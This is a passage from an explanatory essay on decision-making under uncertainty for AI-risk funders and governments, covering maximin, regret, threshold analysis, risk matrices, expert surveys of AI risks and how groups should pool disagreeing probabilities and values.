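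Ellsberg asked people about these choices informally, but later laboratory experiments have repeatedly found the same pattern. The pattern violates Savage's axiom that a choice between two acts should ignore states in which both have the same result. A yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair, so it shouldn't affect either choice. Some of the people Ellsberg asked, including experts who knew the axiom, kept their preferences after he pointed out the violation.

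If people pay to avoid ambiguous bets, they will sometimes turn down a bet with better odds than the one they take. But they may have good reason to be cautious outside the laboratory, where whoever offers a bet often knows more about the odds than they do.

### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose the funder distrusts her probabilities so much that she would rather not use them. She can fund only one of three projects. Project A develops safety methods for companies that are racing, B trains researchers, and C builds equipment for checking compliance with a treaty. In a race, C would do slight harm by taking engineers away from more urgent work. The middle columns show invented gains in value. They ignore the ceiling of 100, which C would slightly exceed under the treaty.

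| Project | Race | Patchy regulation | Treaty | Expected gain | Smallest gain | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 9 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 12 | 1.2 | −1 | 7 |

With her original probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, she should choose A. Under *maximin*, she chooses the project with the largest minimum gain, which is B. Under *minimax regret*, she looks at how far each project falls short of the best choice in each future, and chooses the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. If she picks A and gets a treaty, she regrets the 12 points C would have gained. C's largest shortfall is 7, in the race, and the others could fall further short, so she should choose C.

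Both rules can give strange advice. A funder who became 99 percent sure of a race would still have to choose B under maximin, giving up four points she was almost certain to get. Maximin's advice also depends on whether she counts gains or final values. The race starts at 10 points, so it would end at 16 with A, 12 with B and 9 with C. It is the worst future whichever option she chooses, so maximin favours A if she counts final values. Counting final values makes more sense for someone who cares how bad the world could get, while counting gains suits someone who fears wasting her own money.

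Regret doesn't have this problem, because the starting values cancel. But its ranking of the existing projects can change when someone adds an option that nobody would take. Suppose a fourth project gains 9 points in a race, loses 6 under patchy regulation and gains nothing under a treaty. None of the rules ranks it first. Yet it raises C's largest regret to 10 while B's stays at 9, so a funder who wants to minimize the largest regret should switch from C to B.

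### How likely would a treaty have to be?

The funder may not need to abandon probabilities altogether. Instead of asking for the exact chance of a treaty, she can ask how high it would have to be to change her mind. If patchy regulation stays at 0.30 and the treaty has probability t, the expected gains are

A: 4.5 − 6t  B: 2.3 + t  C: −0.1 + 13t

A and C tie when 19t = 4.6, or t ≈ 0.24. So C is better only if a treaty is more than about 24 percent likely, and B never comes first. Planners call this method *threshold analysis* or break-even analysis. It suits someone who can't justify choosing 10 percent over 5 or 15 but is confident that the probability is below 24 percent. The AI Futures Project's range for something like Plan A goes up to 20 percent, which would still leave A ahead of C.

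The threshold depends on which future loses probability when the treaty gains it. If the probability comes from patchy regulation and the race stays at 60 percent, the treaty must be about 35 percent likely for C to win. B can win only if patchy regulation is more than about 47 percent likely.

### Using a range of probabilities

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a compromise between expected value and maximin in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In their theory, a person has a set of probability distributions, calculates an act's expected utility under each of them, and judges the act by the lowest result. Formally, she chooses the act f that maximises

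min over P in 𝒫 of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where 𝒫 is the set of distributions she takes seriously. This explains Ellsberg's urn. Black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3, so a bet on it is worth 0 at worst and a bet on red is worth 1/3. "Red or yellow" is also worth 1/3 at worst, and "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 for certain. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and if it contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin.

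Suppose the funder thinks the treaty's probability lies between 0.05 and 0.30, and patchy regulation stays at 0.30. Counting gains, A is worth at least 2.7, B at least 2.35 and C at least 0.55, so she picks A. If she raises the top of the treaty's range to 0.40, A's lowest value drops to 2.1 and she picks B. She switches from A to B when the top of the range reaches about 0.36.

A person who can't name a single probability will find it hard to say why her range should stop at 0.35 rather than 0.37, yet here her choice depends on that difference. The rule also ignores every distribution except the least favourable one. The theory properly applies to final outcomes, and if she counts those, A wins with either range because the worst case is always the lowest chance of a treaty.

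### Robust decision making and scenario planning

*Robust decision making*, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research institute RAND, begins with a plan. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it to cope with them. They consider how likely those conditions are only at the end. Water planners in the western United States have used the method because their decisions depend on a future climate that experts disagree about.

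Critics object that the method uses probabilities without saying so. An analyst who tried every way of dividing probability among the funder's three futures would find that C has the highest expected gain in 62 percent of cases, A in 29 percent and B in 9 percent. Treating the 62 percent as strong support for C means weighting every division equally, and so accepting an average probability of one third for the treaty, far more than the funder believes.

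Defenders reply that analysts should use the cases to find the boundary, which for A and C is the one calculated above, rather than count them. People can then argue about which side of the boundary they are on. This answers the objection as long as analysts don't report percentages. Analysts still have to choose which assumptions to vary and how far. Calling a future possible is a weaker claim than giving it a probability, but leaving a future out amounts in practice to giving it a probability of zero.

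Scenario planners usually work with far fewer cases. The research organisation Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for AI governance because neither experts nor forecasters have predicted AI reliably. A planner might combine three arrival dates with three levels of alignment difficulty and test each policy in all nine scenarios. This can reveal interactions she would miss by considering each factor separately. For example, someone who generally prefers AI to come late might want it sooner if alignment is easy.

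The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features of the future with 47 possible values between them, which gives more than 15 million scenarios. They used expert forecasts to reduce these to four. As Convergence Analysis says, those four scenarios are only as good as the forecasts behind them.

It also concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners eventually have to decide which scenarios are likelier. It responds that scenarios complement forecasts by showing which questions are worth forecasting. This seems right. The funder can see from her scenarios that the chance of a treaty matters a great deal if it could be near 24 percent, and hardly at all if everyone agrees that it is below 10. But the scenarios aren't enough for her to make the choice if some informed people put the chance at 10 percent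 and others at 40.

### Likelihood and severity on a grid

Many organisations avoid multiplication by placing each risk on a grid of likelihood against severity, called a *risk matrix*. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that these grids can rank risks wrongly. He found that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

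A small grid can rank a risk with a lower expected loss above one with a higher expected loss. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both figures are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above it and "high" if both are. A risk with a likelihood of 0.60 and a severity of 0.15 counts as medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. One with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 counts as low, despite its higher expected loss of 0.14.

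The ranking is wrong for every such pair if likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75, because the risks rated low then have expected losses above 0.125 and those rated medium have losses below it. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, points out that a random ranking beats the grid in cases like this, where likelihood falls as severity rises. Cox warned, in a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, that such negative correlation "may be common in practice". AI risks plausibly follow this pattern, since an accident that kills everyone is less likely than one that kills a hundred people.

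Even a correct ranking of risks or projects doesn't show how to divide a budget. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that funding projects in order of rank may not reduce risk the most when their results are correlated. Suppose the funder can afford two of three projects aimed at the same danger. The first two each have a 50 percent chance of averting it, but they depend on the same theory and succeed or fail together. The third has a 40 percent chance and is independent of the others. Funding the top two gives her a 50 percent chance of averting the danger, while funding the first and third gives her a chance of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70 percent.

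### MIT's ratings of 24 AI risks

The largest current attempt to rank the dangers of AI is Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in a three-round Delphi panel on 24 risks. For each risk in their field, they divided 100 points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity:

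| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | With precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% |

A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so it includes events far short of extinction. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing one.

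A risk can have a higher average score than another whose expected loss is larger. In the definitions MIT FutureTech gave the experts, most steps on the scale multiply the harm by about 100. A "severe" financial loss is between $100 million and $10 billion, and a "catastrophic" one starts at $100 billion. Averaging the levels treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to the step from 1 to 2. A risk that is certain to cause severe losses scores 4.0, with an expected loss of at most $10 billion. One that is equally likely to cause a negligible loss or a catastrophic one scores only 3.0, but its expected loss is at least $50 billion.

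MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that both axes of the project's chart of severity against likelihood come from the same answers. Severity is the average level, which already takes probability into account, and likelihood is the combined probability of the top three levels, so multiplying them would count probability twice. Using likelihood alone would treat one death the same as a million, because the third level begins with a single death.

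The probabilities of catastrophe are more useful than the averages because they separate competitive dynamics from dangerous capabilities, which have the same severity score. But the 95 percent confidence intervals of all five risks overlap, so their order means little. The risk categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities or under weapons, so a funder can't add up the rows as if they were mutually exclusive.

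The last column matters most to a funder because it shows how much experts think effort could change each probability. They estimate that precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 10 points for both dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, though the chance for competitive dynamics starts lower. But the study doesn't specify the precautions or their cost, and experts may have imagined different ones, so nobody can use these figures to work out what the next unit of effort would achieve. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the larger reductions may be larger simply because those risks started higher.

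### Can governments use estimates of extinction risk?

Predicting human extinction is harder than predicting a $100 billion loss. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of extinction risk. They say that a government that limits people's freedom owes them reasons, and that forecasters can't give any. They don't object to private funders using the estimates.

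Estimates of the chance of extinction by AI rest on personal judgement, because nothing in the past resembles it and no theory lets forecasters derive a probability. Car insurers, by contrast, can use past cases, and astronomers have a theory that lets them infer how often large asteroids should hit from thousands of smaller impacts. People's judgements about AI differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants argued for months, with prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

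Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whom to trust about rare dangers, because they can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates those dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to reveal the difference with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

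Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions about events of every likelihood. If both answered the same 1,000 questions about events with chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 percent, the cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, but only about five would. That would be fairly good evidence against her. If the true chances were one in a million, 300 questions would be enough. The stronger part of the objection is that nobody has hundreds of resolved questions that resemble extinction by AI.

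Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They prefer forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, which people can check within a few years. But these forecasts have also been poor. Convergence Analysis notes that Metaculus forecasts in a 2019 tournament on AI progress only narrowly beat chance, and Todd found that experts and superforecasters had both expected too little progress.

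Narayanan and Kapoor set out a fuller alternative in their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and want governments to concentrate on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm from any source, and to fund research that reduces uncertainty. They oppose drastic measures based on the prospect of superintelligence, and think such measures would do great damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

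In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcast Doom Debates accused the pair of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no record of similar events. But the pair accept that people can give probabilities to unique events. They deny that a government can justify restrictions with numbers it can't explain.

A commenter on their essay made a better objection. If the risk is too uncertain to justify restricting AI, it is also too uncertain to support their claim that restrictions would probably increase it. A government that does nothing is also making a decision about the risk. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asked why they shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

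Threshold analysis shows when the disagreement over probabilities matters. Suppose a rule would cost the United States $100 billion and remove a tenth of the extinction risk. If a life is worth $10 million, the figure Jones used, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. The rule is then worth its cost if the risk is above

100 billion / (0.1 × 3,400 trillion) ≈ 0.03 percent

Both medians from the 2022 tournament are far above this threshold, so the eightfold gap between them makes no difference. If the rule removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise to about 2.9 percent. The AI experts' median would then be just above it, and the superforecasters' median well below.

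Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the threshold is low only because the loss is so large, and that this kind of reasoning can justify almost any restriction. The calculation also assumes that the rule lowers the risk, and they deny that limits on AI development do so. Another commenter noted that asteroid risk has an obvious baseline, the chance of impact if nobody acts, but AI risk has none because companies make their systems more controllable as part of building a good product. A government could therefore accept the forecasters' estimates of extinction risk and still not know whether a particular rule would raise or lower it.

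## How should a group decide when its members disagree about likelihood, goodness or both?

So far one funder has made every judgement herself. But foundations have boards, and governments have ministers and voters, so one decision has to combine several people's probabilities and values. This can be difficult even when everyone favours the same option, because their reasons may contradict each other.

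### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose a foundation's two board members, Maria and Tom, are considering a grant to help set up a national AI agency. The agency will either slow AI development down or speed it up. Maria wants it slowed down, Tom wants it sped up, and each thinks the agency will do what they want. Both value doing nothing at 0.

| | Probability: slows AI | Probability: speeds up AI | Value: slows AI | Value: speeds up AI | Expected value |
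|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 0.9 | 0.1 | +10 | −30 | +6 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.9 | −30 | +10 | +6 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

They vote unanimously for the grant, although averaging their values makes it worth −10 whatever the agency does. Its expected value is therefore −10 under any forecast, including the average of their own.

Members can agree on a choice while disagreeing about both the likelihood and the goodness of its outcomes. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity*. In his example, a poor, traditional country can have a free bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and want the bridge because they expect a little more convenience and no threat to their traditions.

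The algebra is simplest for two opposite bets. Option A gives outcome c if event E happens and c′ if it doesn't, and option B does the reverse. A person's expected value for A minus her expected value for B is

[P(E) − P(not E)] × [u(c) − u(c′)]

If two people disagree about which event is likelier and also about which outcome is better, both brackets change sign and their product stays positive. In Savage's theory, there are infinitely many such cases whenever the two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

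Mongin argues against the *Pareto principle*, which requires a group to prefer whatever all its members prefer. He argues that one person's preference is not in itself a reason for anyone else. Someone deciding for the group has to look at the members' reasons, and if those conflict, the members' agreement on an option can't settle whether the group should choose it. He doesn't conclude that the group should reject the option. The −10 in the table depends on the further assumption that Maria and Tom should be weighted equally.

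A unanimous vote can still be binding under the democratic principle that people should make their own laws, which Mongin distinguishes from the Pareto principle. The foundation's rules may require it to make the grant, but its chair shouldn't cite the vote as evidence that the grant is a good idea.

Groups can also agree on a voting rule because their members hold incompatible beliefs. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which voters consider requiring a two-thirds majority for an amendment. The amendment's supporters believe that more than two thirds of voters agree with them, and its opponents believe the same of their side. Everyone therefore welcomes the rule, though at most one side can be right. To avoid this problem, the paper judges voting rules by a common set of beliefs.

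### Why separate pooling conflicts with unanimity

The board could avoid spurious unanimity by pooling its members' probabilities and values separately, as in the bottom row of the table. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove that this limits how the group can form its beliefs. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. They also assume that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and never chooses an option if there is another that every member prefers. Only procedures that take the group's beliefs from a single member, called a dictator, meet all these conditions.

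Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a similar result without requiring separate pooling. He considers one group with fixed opinions and asks whether its preferences can satisfy both Savage's axioms and the Pareto principle. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives exact conditions for two people in a related framework:

- Both members and the group maximise expected value, and the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state.
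- The members have different probabilities.
- Their values differ by more than the choice of zero and unit, and are not exact opposites.

If a group of two must prefer whatever both members prefer, it has to adopt all of one member's probabilities and values. If it must also side with a member who has a preference when the other is indifferent, no group ranking is possible.

The proof starts from a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the group's expected value must be a weighted sum of the members' expected values. Call the weights a for Maria and b for Tom, and consider an option that produces outcome x in state s and something worth 0 in every other state. Then

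p_G(s)u_G(x) = a × p_M(s)u_M(x) + b × p_T(s)u_T(x)

where G stands for the group. If x is certain, the probabilities drop out:

u_G(x) = a × u_M(x) + b × u_T(x)

Substituting this into the equation above gives

a[p_G(s) − p_M(s)]u_M(x) + b[p_G(s) − p_T(s)]u_T(x) = 0

This has to hold for every outcome, and Maria's values are not a multiple of Tom's, so both terms must be zero. The group's probabilities can't equal both Maria's and Tom's, so either a or b must be zero, which means the group ignores one of them.

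If the board gives both members equal weights of a half, the grant has to be worth +6 to the group, because it is worth +6 to each member. Each of the two possible results has to contribute +3. But the group values each result at −10, so each would need a probability of −0.3, which is impossible.

The conditions are stricter for larger groups, which have to take their probabilities from one member if each member cares about some choice that leaves all the others indifferent. If the members' values overlap more than this, a compromise may exist.

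The group can also avoid dictatorship by letting the value of an outcome depend on the state. It can then add up its members' expected values, but its beliefs can no longer be inferred from its preferences, which was also the problem with the funder's choices between a race and a treaty. When Mongin uses the method of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind to restore definite probabilities, a weaker form of dictatorship returns, in which a member may dictate only the relative probabilities of some states.

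### Respecting fewer agreements

Most economists who have worked on the problem keep expected value and weaken the Pareto principle. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) apply the principle only to choices that depend on events to which all members assign the same probability. The group's values must then be a weighted average of its members' values, and its probabilities must be a weighted average of their probabilities.

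Maria and Tom disagree about the only event relevant to the grant, so their unanimous vote is not binding under this rule. The board can use the −10 or choose other weights. If each member gets the same weight for probabilities as for values, the grant has a positive expected value only when one of them has about 90 percent of the weight.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) propose a different test. Everyone must prefer the option on their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one probability distribution under which they would all prefer it if they shared it. Maria supports the grant if the chance that the agency slows AI down is above 0.75, and Tom supports it if that chance is below 0.25. No single probability meets both conditions, so the grant fails the test.

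The test is less strict than it sounds. Suppose Maria and Tom each value the result they dislike at −5 instead of −30. Maria then supports the grant if the chance of a slowdown is above 1/3, and Tom supports it if the chance is below 2/3. A shared probability of 0.5 would justify the grant for both, although neither believes that figure. Their forecasts differ as much as before, but the difference matters less because each member now has more to gain than to lose. Averaging gives the same result here, valuing the grant at +2.5.

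The 2014 test leaves many pairs of options unranked, so a board that wants a complete ranking needs an averaging rule. The test suits a board that only wants to know which unanimous votes to trust, because its members don't have to agree on weights.

### When members know different things

Even shared probabilities can mislead a group if its members have different evidence. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem as *complementary ignorance*, a term from work by Mongin and Marcus Pivato. Suppose three horses look equally likely to win a race. One person learns that horse 1 is lame, and another learns that horse 2 is. Each now gives horse 3 a probability of one half, so they agree that a bet on horse 3 is as good as a bet against it. The restricted Pareto principle then requires the group to be indifferent too, even though its members' combined evidence shows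 that horse 3 will win.

Averaging gives horse 3 a probability of one half, but the right answer is 1, which *geometric pooling* gives. In this method, the group multiplies its members' probabilities for each state, takes the square root if there are two members, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Horses 1 and 2 each get zero from one member, so their products are zero and horse 3 gets a probability of 1.

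In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. Say that 5 of the 100 balls are white. Anyone who draws a white ball will give a probability of 0.05 that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person must also have drawn white for that to happen. If both report 0.05, an observer who knows the set-up can work out that both drew white, so the number is certainly even. Averaging their reports gives 0.05. Geometric pooling also gives 0.05 if they report only on "even" and "odd", but it gives 1 if they report on all four combinations of draws. A group therefore has to ask about states in enough detail to reveal its members' private evidence.

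Talking also helps, because when the two people hear each other's estimates, each can infer what the other drew and revise their answer to 1. This is a good argument for the repeated rounds of a Delphi panel, although Mongin suspects that no fixed number of rounds is always enough.

Geometric pooling has another advantage. Dietrich (2021) shows in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that if a group is to maximise expected value at any one time and revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, then, under mild further conditions, it must average its members' values and pool their probabilities geometrically.

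Suppose the board learns that the agency's first director has a record of strict regulation, which is three times as likely if the agency will slow AI down than if it won't. If Maria and Tom average their probabilities and then update, they go from 0.5 to 0.75. If they update first, Maria reaches 0.96 and Tom 0.25, which average to 0.61. Geometric pooling gives 0.75 whether they pool before or after updating. The grant is still worth −10, because changing how they pool their beliefs doesn't change their values.

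The choice of method matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent and another at 0.01 percent, the average is about 25 percent, but geometric pooling gives 1 percent. Under geometric pooling, a single forecaster who says zero forces the group's answer to zero, which is right if she has information that rules out extinction but not if she is merely stubborn. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* observes that people's beliefs can differ for reasons other than their information, and this seems true of much disagreement about AI, where forecasters have read the same papers. Geometric pooling is a poor choice for such forecasts unless someone first checks the extreme answers.

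### When members have ranges instead of numbers

Members who can't name a single probability might find it easier to compromise. Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016) studied people who have a range of probabilities and prefer an option only if it is better under every probability in the range. A group of such people that respects unanimity can give weight to everyone only if their ranges overlap. If Maria's range for a slowdown were 0.5 to 0.9 and Tom's 0.3 to 0.6, the group could use probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6.

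Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that overlap is not enough if people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In his model a person attaches a penalty c(p) to each distribution p. The penalty is zero for the distributions she finds most plausible and larger for the rest. She considers option f at least as good as g if

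Σ p(s)u(f(s)) + c(p) ≥ Σ p(s)u(g(s)) for every p

so an implausible distribution has to count heavily against f before it can block the choice. Nakamura assumes that each member cares about some pair of outcomes that leaves the others indifferent. The group then has to ignore somebody unless all its members share a most plausible distribution. If Maria's is 0.60 and Tom's is 0.61, no compromise is possible.

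The theorem counts any conflict with unanimity as a failure, however rare or trivial, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. For example, a board that settled on 0.605 would break the Pareto principle only in choices that depend on the difference between 60 and 61 percent.

Ranges also allow people to reserve judgement, and Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find that unanimity in reserving judgement can be spurious too, even among people with identical ranges. Suppose Maria and Tom both put the chance of a slowdown somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. For each of them the grant's expected value runs from −22 to +2, so neither can say that doing nothing is better. Maria hesitates because the grant is worth +2 to her if the chance is 0.8, and Tom because it is worth +2 to him if the chance is 0.2. If the board treats their shared hesitation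 as binding, it can't say that doing nothing is better either, although the grant is worth −10 on their averaged values at every probability.

Kurata and Nakamura prove that a principle that always respects such hesitation leads to a severe impossibility. They propose a weaker principle that disregards spurious cases. According to the companion paper *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), the resulting rules ensure that every combination of the members' probabilities is respected by at least one probability the group keeps. A board following this approach would include its members' disagreements in its analysis instead of reducing them to a convenient middle position.

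### Dividing the judgements between forecasters and accountable bodies

A board can check for spurious unanimity before it votes. Each member writes down her probabilities and values, and someone calculates the expected value for every pairing:

| | Maria's values | Tom's values |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's probabilities | +6 | −26 |
| Tom's probabilities | −26 | +6 |

If Tom convinced Maria that his forecast was right, she would oppose the grant, and if she convinced him of hers, he would change his position too. They should therefore compare evidence before they bargain. If both settled on a probability of 0.5, each would expect −10 and vote against the grant. If they bargained first, Maria might give something up to win Tom's support for a grant that neither would want after an hour's discussion.

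Once members have compared evidence, they can settle any remaining disagreement about values only by bargaining or voting. Mongin explains that disagreements about facts deserve different treatment from disagreements about values because people can claim authority over their own aims but not over facts, so factual judgements should be open to criticism. This supports having forecasters set the probabilities and an accountable body, such as a legislature or a board, set the values.

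The arrangement matters most where experts and the public want different things, as the German surveys found for AI that surpasses human abilities. If a government relied on experts to judge both how likely and how good an outcome is, its choice of forecasters would also settle a moral question.

Value judgments still depend on facts, as they did for the panel that had to rate "a treaty". Mongin's example is a hole in the ozone layer, which people dislike because of what they have learned about it from science. The legislators must therefore be able to send a question back to the forecasters when they find that answering it requires a forecast.

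By Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem, such a system will sometimes reject a policy that everyone involved supports. Such a rejection is easier to defend when the members are deciding on behalf of other people. If Maria and Tom were spending their own money and would bear all the consequences themselves, a chair would need a much better reason than an average to overrule them.

### Dividing a budget among worldviews

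Some moral disagreements are never resolved, and even a single funder may be torn between moral views. Coefficient Giving has described a policy of *worldview diversification*, under which it divides its money among several outlooks it finds plausible instead of giving everything to the one under which its money appears to do the most good. One outlook may give great weight to future generations, while another focuses on people alive today or on animals.

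Suppose a funder gives a probability of 0.6 to a worldview on which the first unit spent on preventing extinction is worth 1,000 and the first unit spent on malaria nets is worth 1. She gives 0.4 to a second worldview, on which those values are 0 and 10. The expected values are 600 for prevention and 4.6 for nets, so with logarithmic returns prevention should get over 99 percent of the budget. But the two worldviews may have no common unit. If she divides the first worldview's figures by 1,000, which leaves their ratio unchanged, nets should get 87 percent.

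Splitting the budget 60 to 40 avoids having to choose an exchange rate between the two moralities, and prevents one worldview from receiving the whole budget because its claimed stakes are larger. Diversification therefore suits disagreements about what matters, though it can sacrifice a lot of value if the stakes are comparable and one morality's are vastly larger. People who disagree only about when AI will arrive share a scale of value, so the funder can include their disagreement in her probabilities and use the marginal rule.

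Members with separate budgets can also cancel out each other's work. If Maria spends her share on a campaign that delays AI by a month and Tom spends his on one that brings it forward by a month, both have wasted their money. They would both do better if they agreed to spend it on something neither opposes.

### Trades and bets

Members who expect different futures can often trade resources now for resources later. Suppose Maria and Tom control separate budgets for different projects, and money is useless once powerful AI has arrived. Maria thinks there is a 0.2 chance that powerful AI won't have arrived by 2031, and Tom thinks there is a 0.8 chance. Tom offers Maria $10 million now for $15 million of her budget in 2031 if it hasn't arrived by then.

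If a dollar does equal good on either project at either date, Maria expects to gain 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 7 and Tom expects to gain 0.8 × 15 − 10 = 2. At any single probability, one person's expected gain is the other's expected loss, so the deal is a bet that both like only because they disagree about the probability.

Suppose Maria's project is urgent, so a dollar in 2031 does half as much for it as a dollar today. Tom's training programme isn't ready, so a dollar today does half as much for it as a dollar in 2031. Tom gives Maria $10 million now, and she gives him $10 million in 2031.

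| Deal | Maria's expected gain | Tom's expected gain | Maria's gain at a shared 0.6 | Tom's gain at a shared 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million now for $15 million later, equal needs | 7 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| $10 million now for $10 million later, different needs | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

The swap passes the 2014 test of Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler because both parties would gain if they agreed on any probability above 0.5. It moves money to the times when money is most useful, and the difference in forecasts only makes the deal more attractive.

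A bet can do harm even though it only moves money from one person to another. If Maria and Tom each have $10 million and wager $5 million on next year's progress in AI, one will end up with $15 million and the other with $5 million. If their two projects are equally valuable and have logarithmic returns, the bet lowers their combined achievement whoever wins, since ln 15 + ln 5 is less than 2 × ln 10. Bets between countries can be far worse. *Philippe Mongin*, an obituary, illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

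Small bets are still useful, because they record what people believe and give them a reason to be accurate. A foundation might also want to move some money towards members whose forecasts keep coming true, and it can do that with stakes too small to distort its spending.

Judging deals by a range of probabilities gives people some protection against betting. Nakamura cites earlier results showing that, in markets where the total to be shared out is certain, no bet can appeal to all the traders as long as at least one probability lies in everyone's range. Suppose Maria puts the chance that AI will not have arrived by 2031 between 0.1 and 0.5, and Tom puts it between 0.4 and 0.9. No deal like Tom's original offer can then appeal to both of them, whatever the price, because at 0.45, which lies in both ranges, one of them would expect to lose exactly what the other expected to gain.
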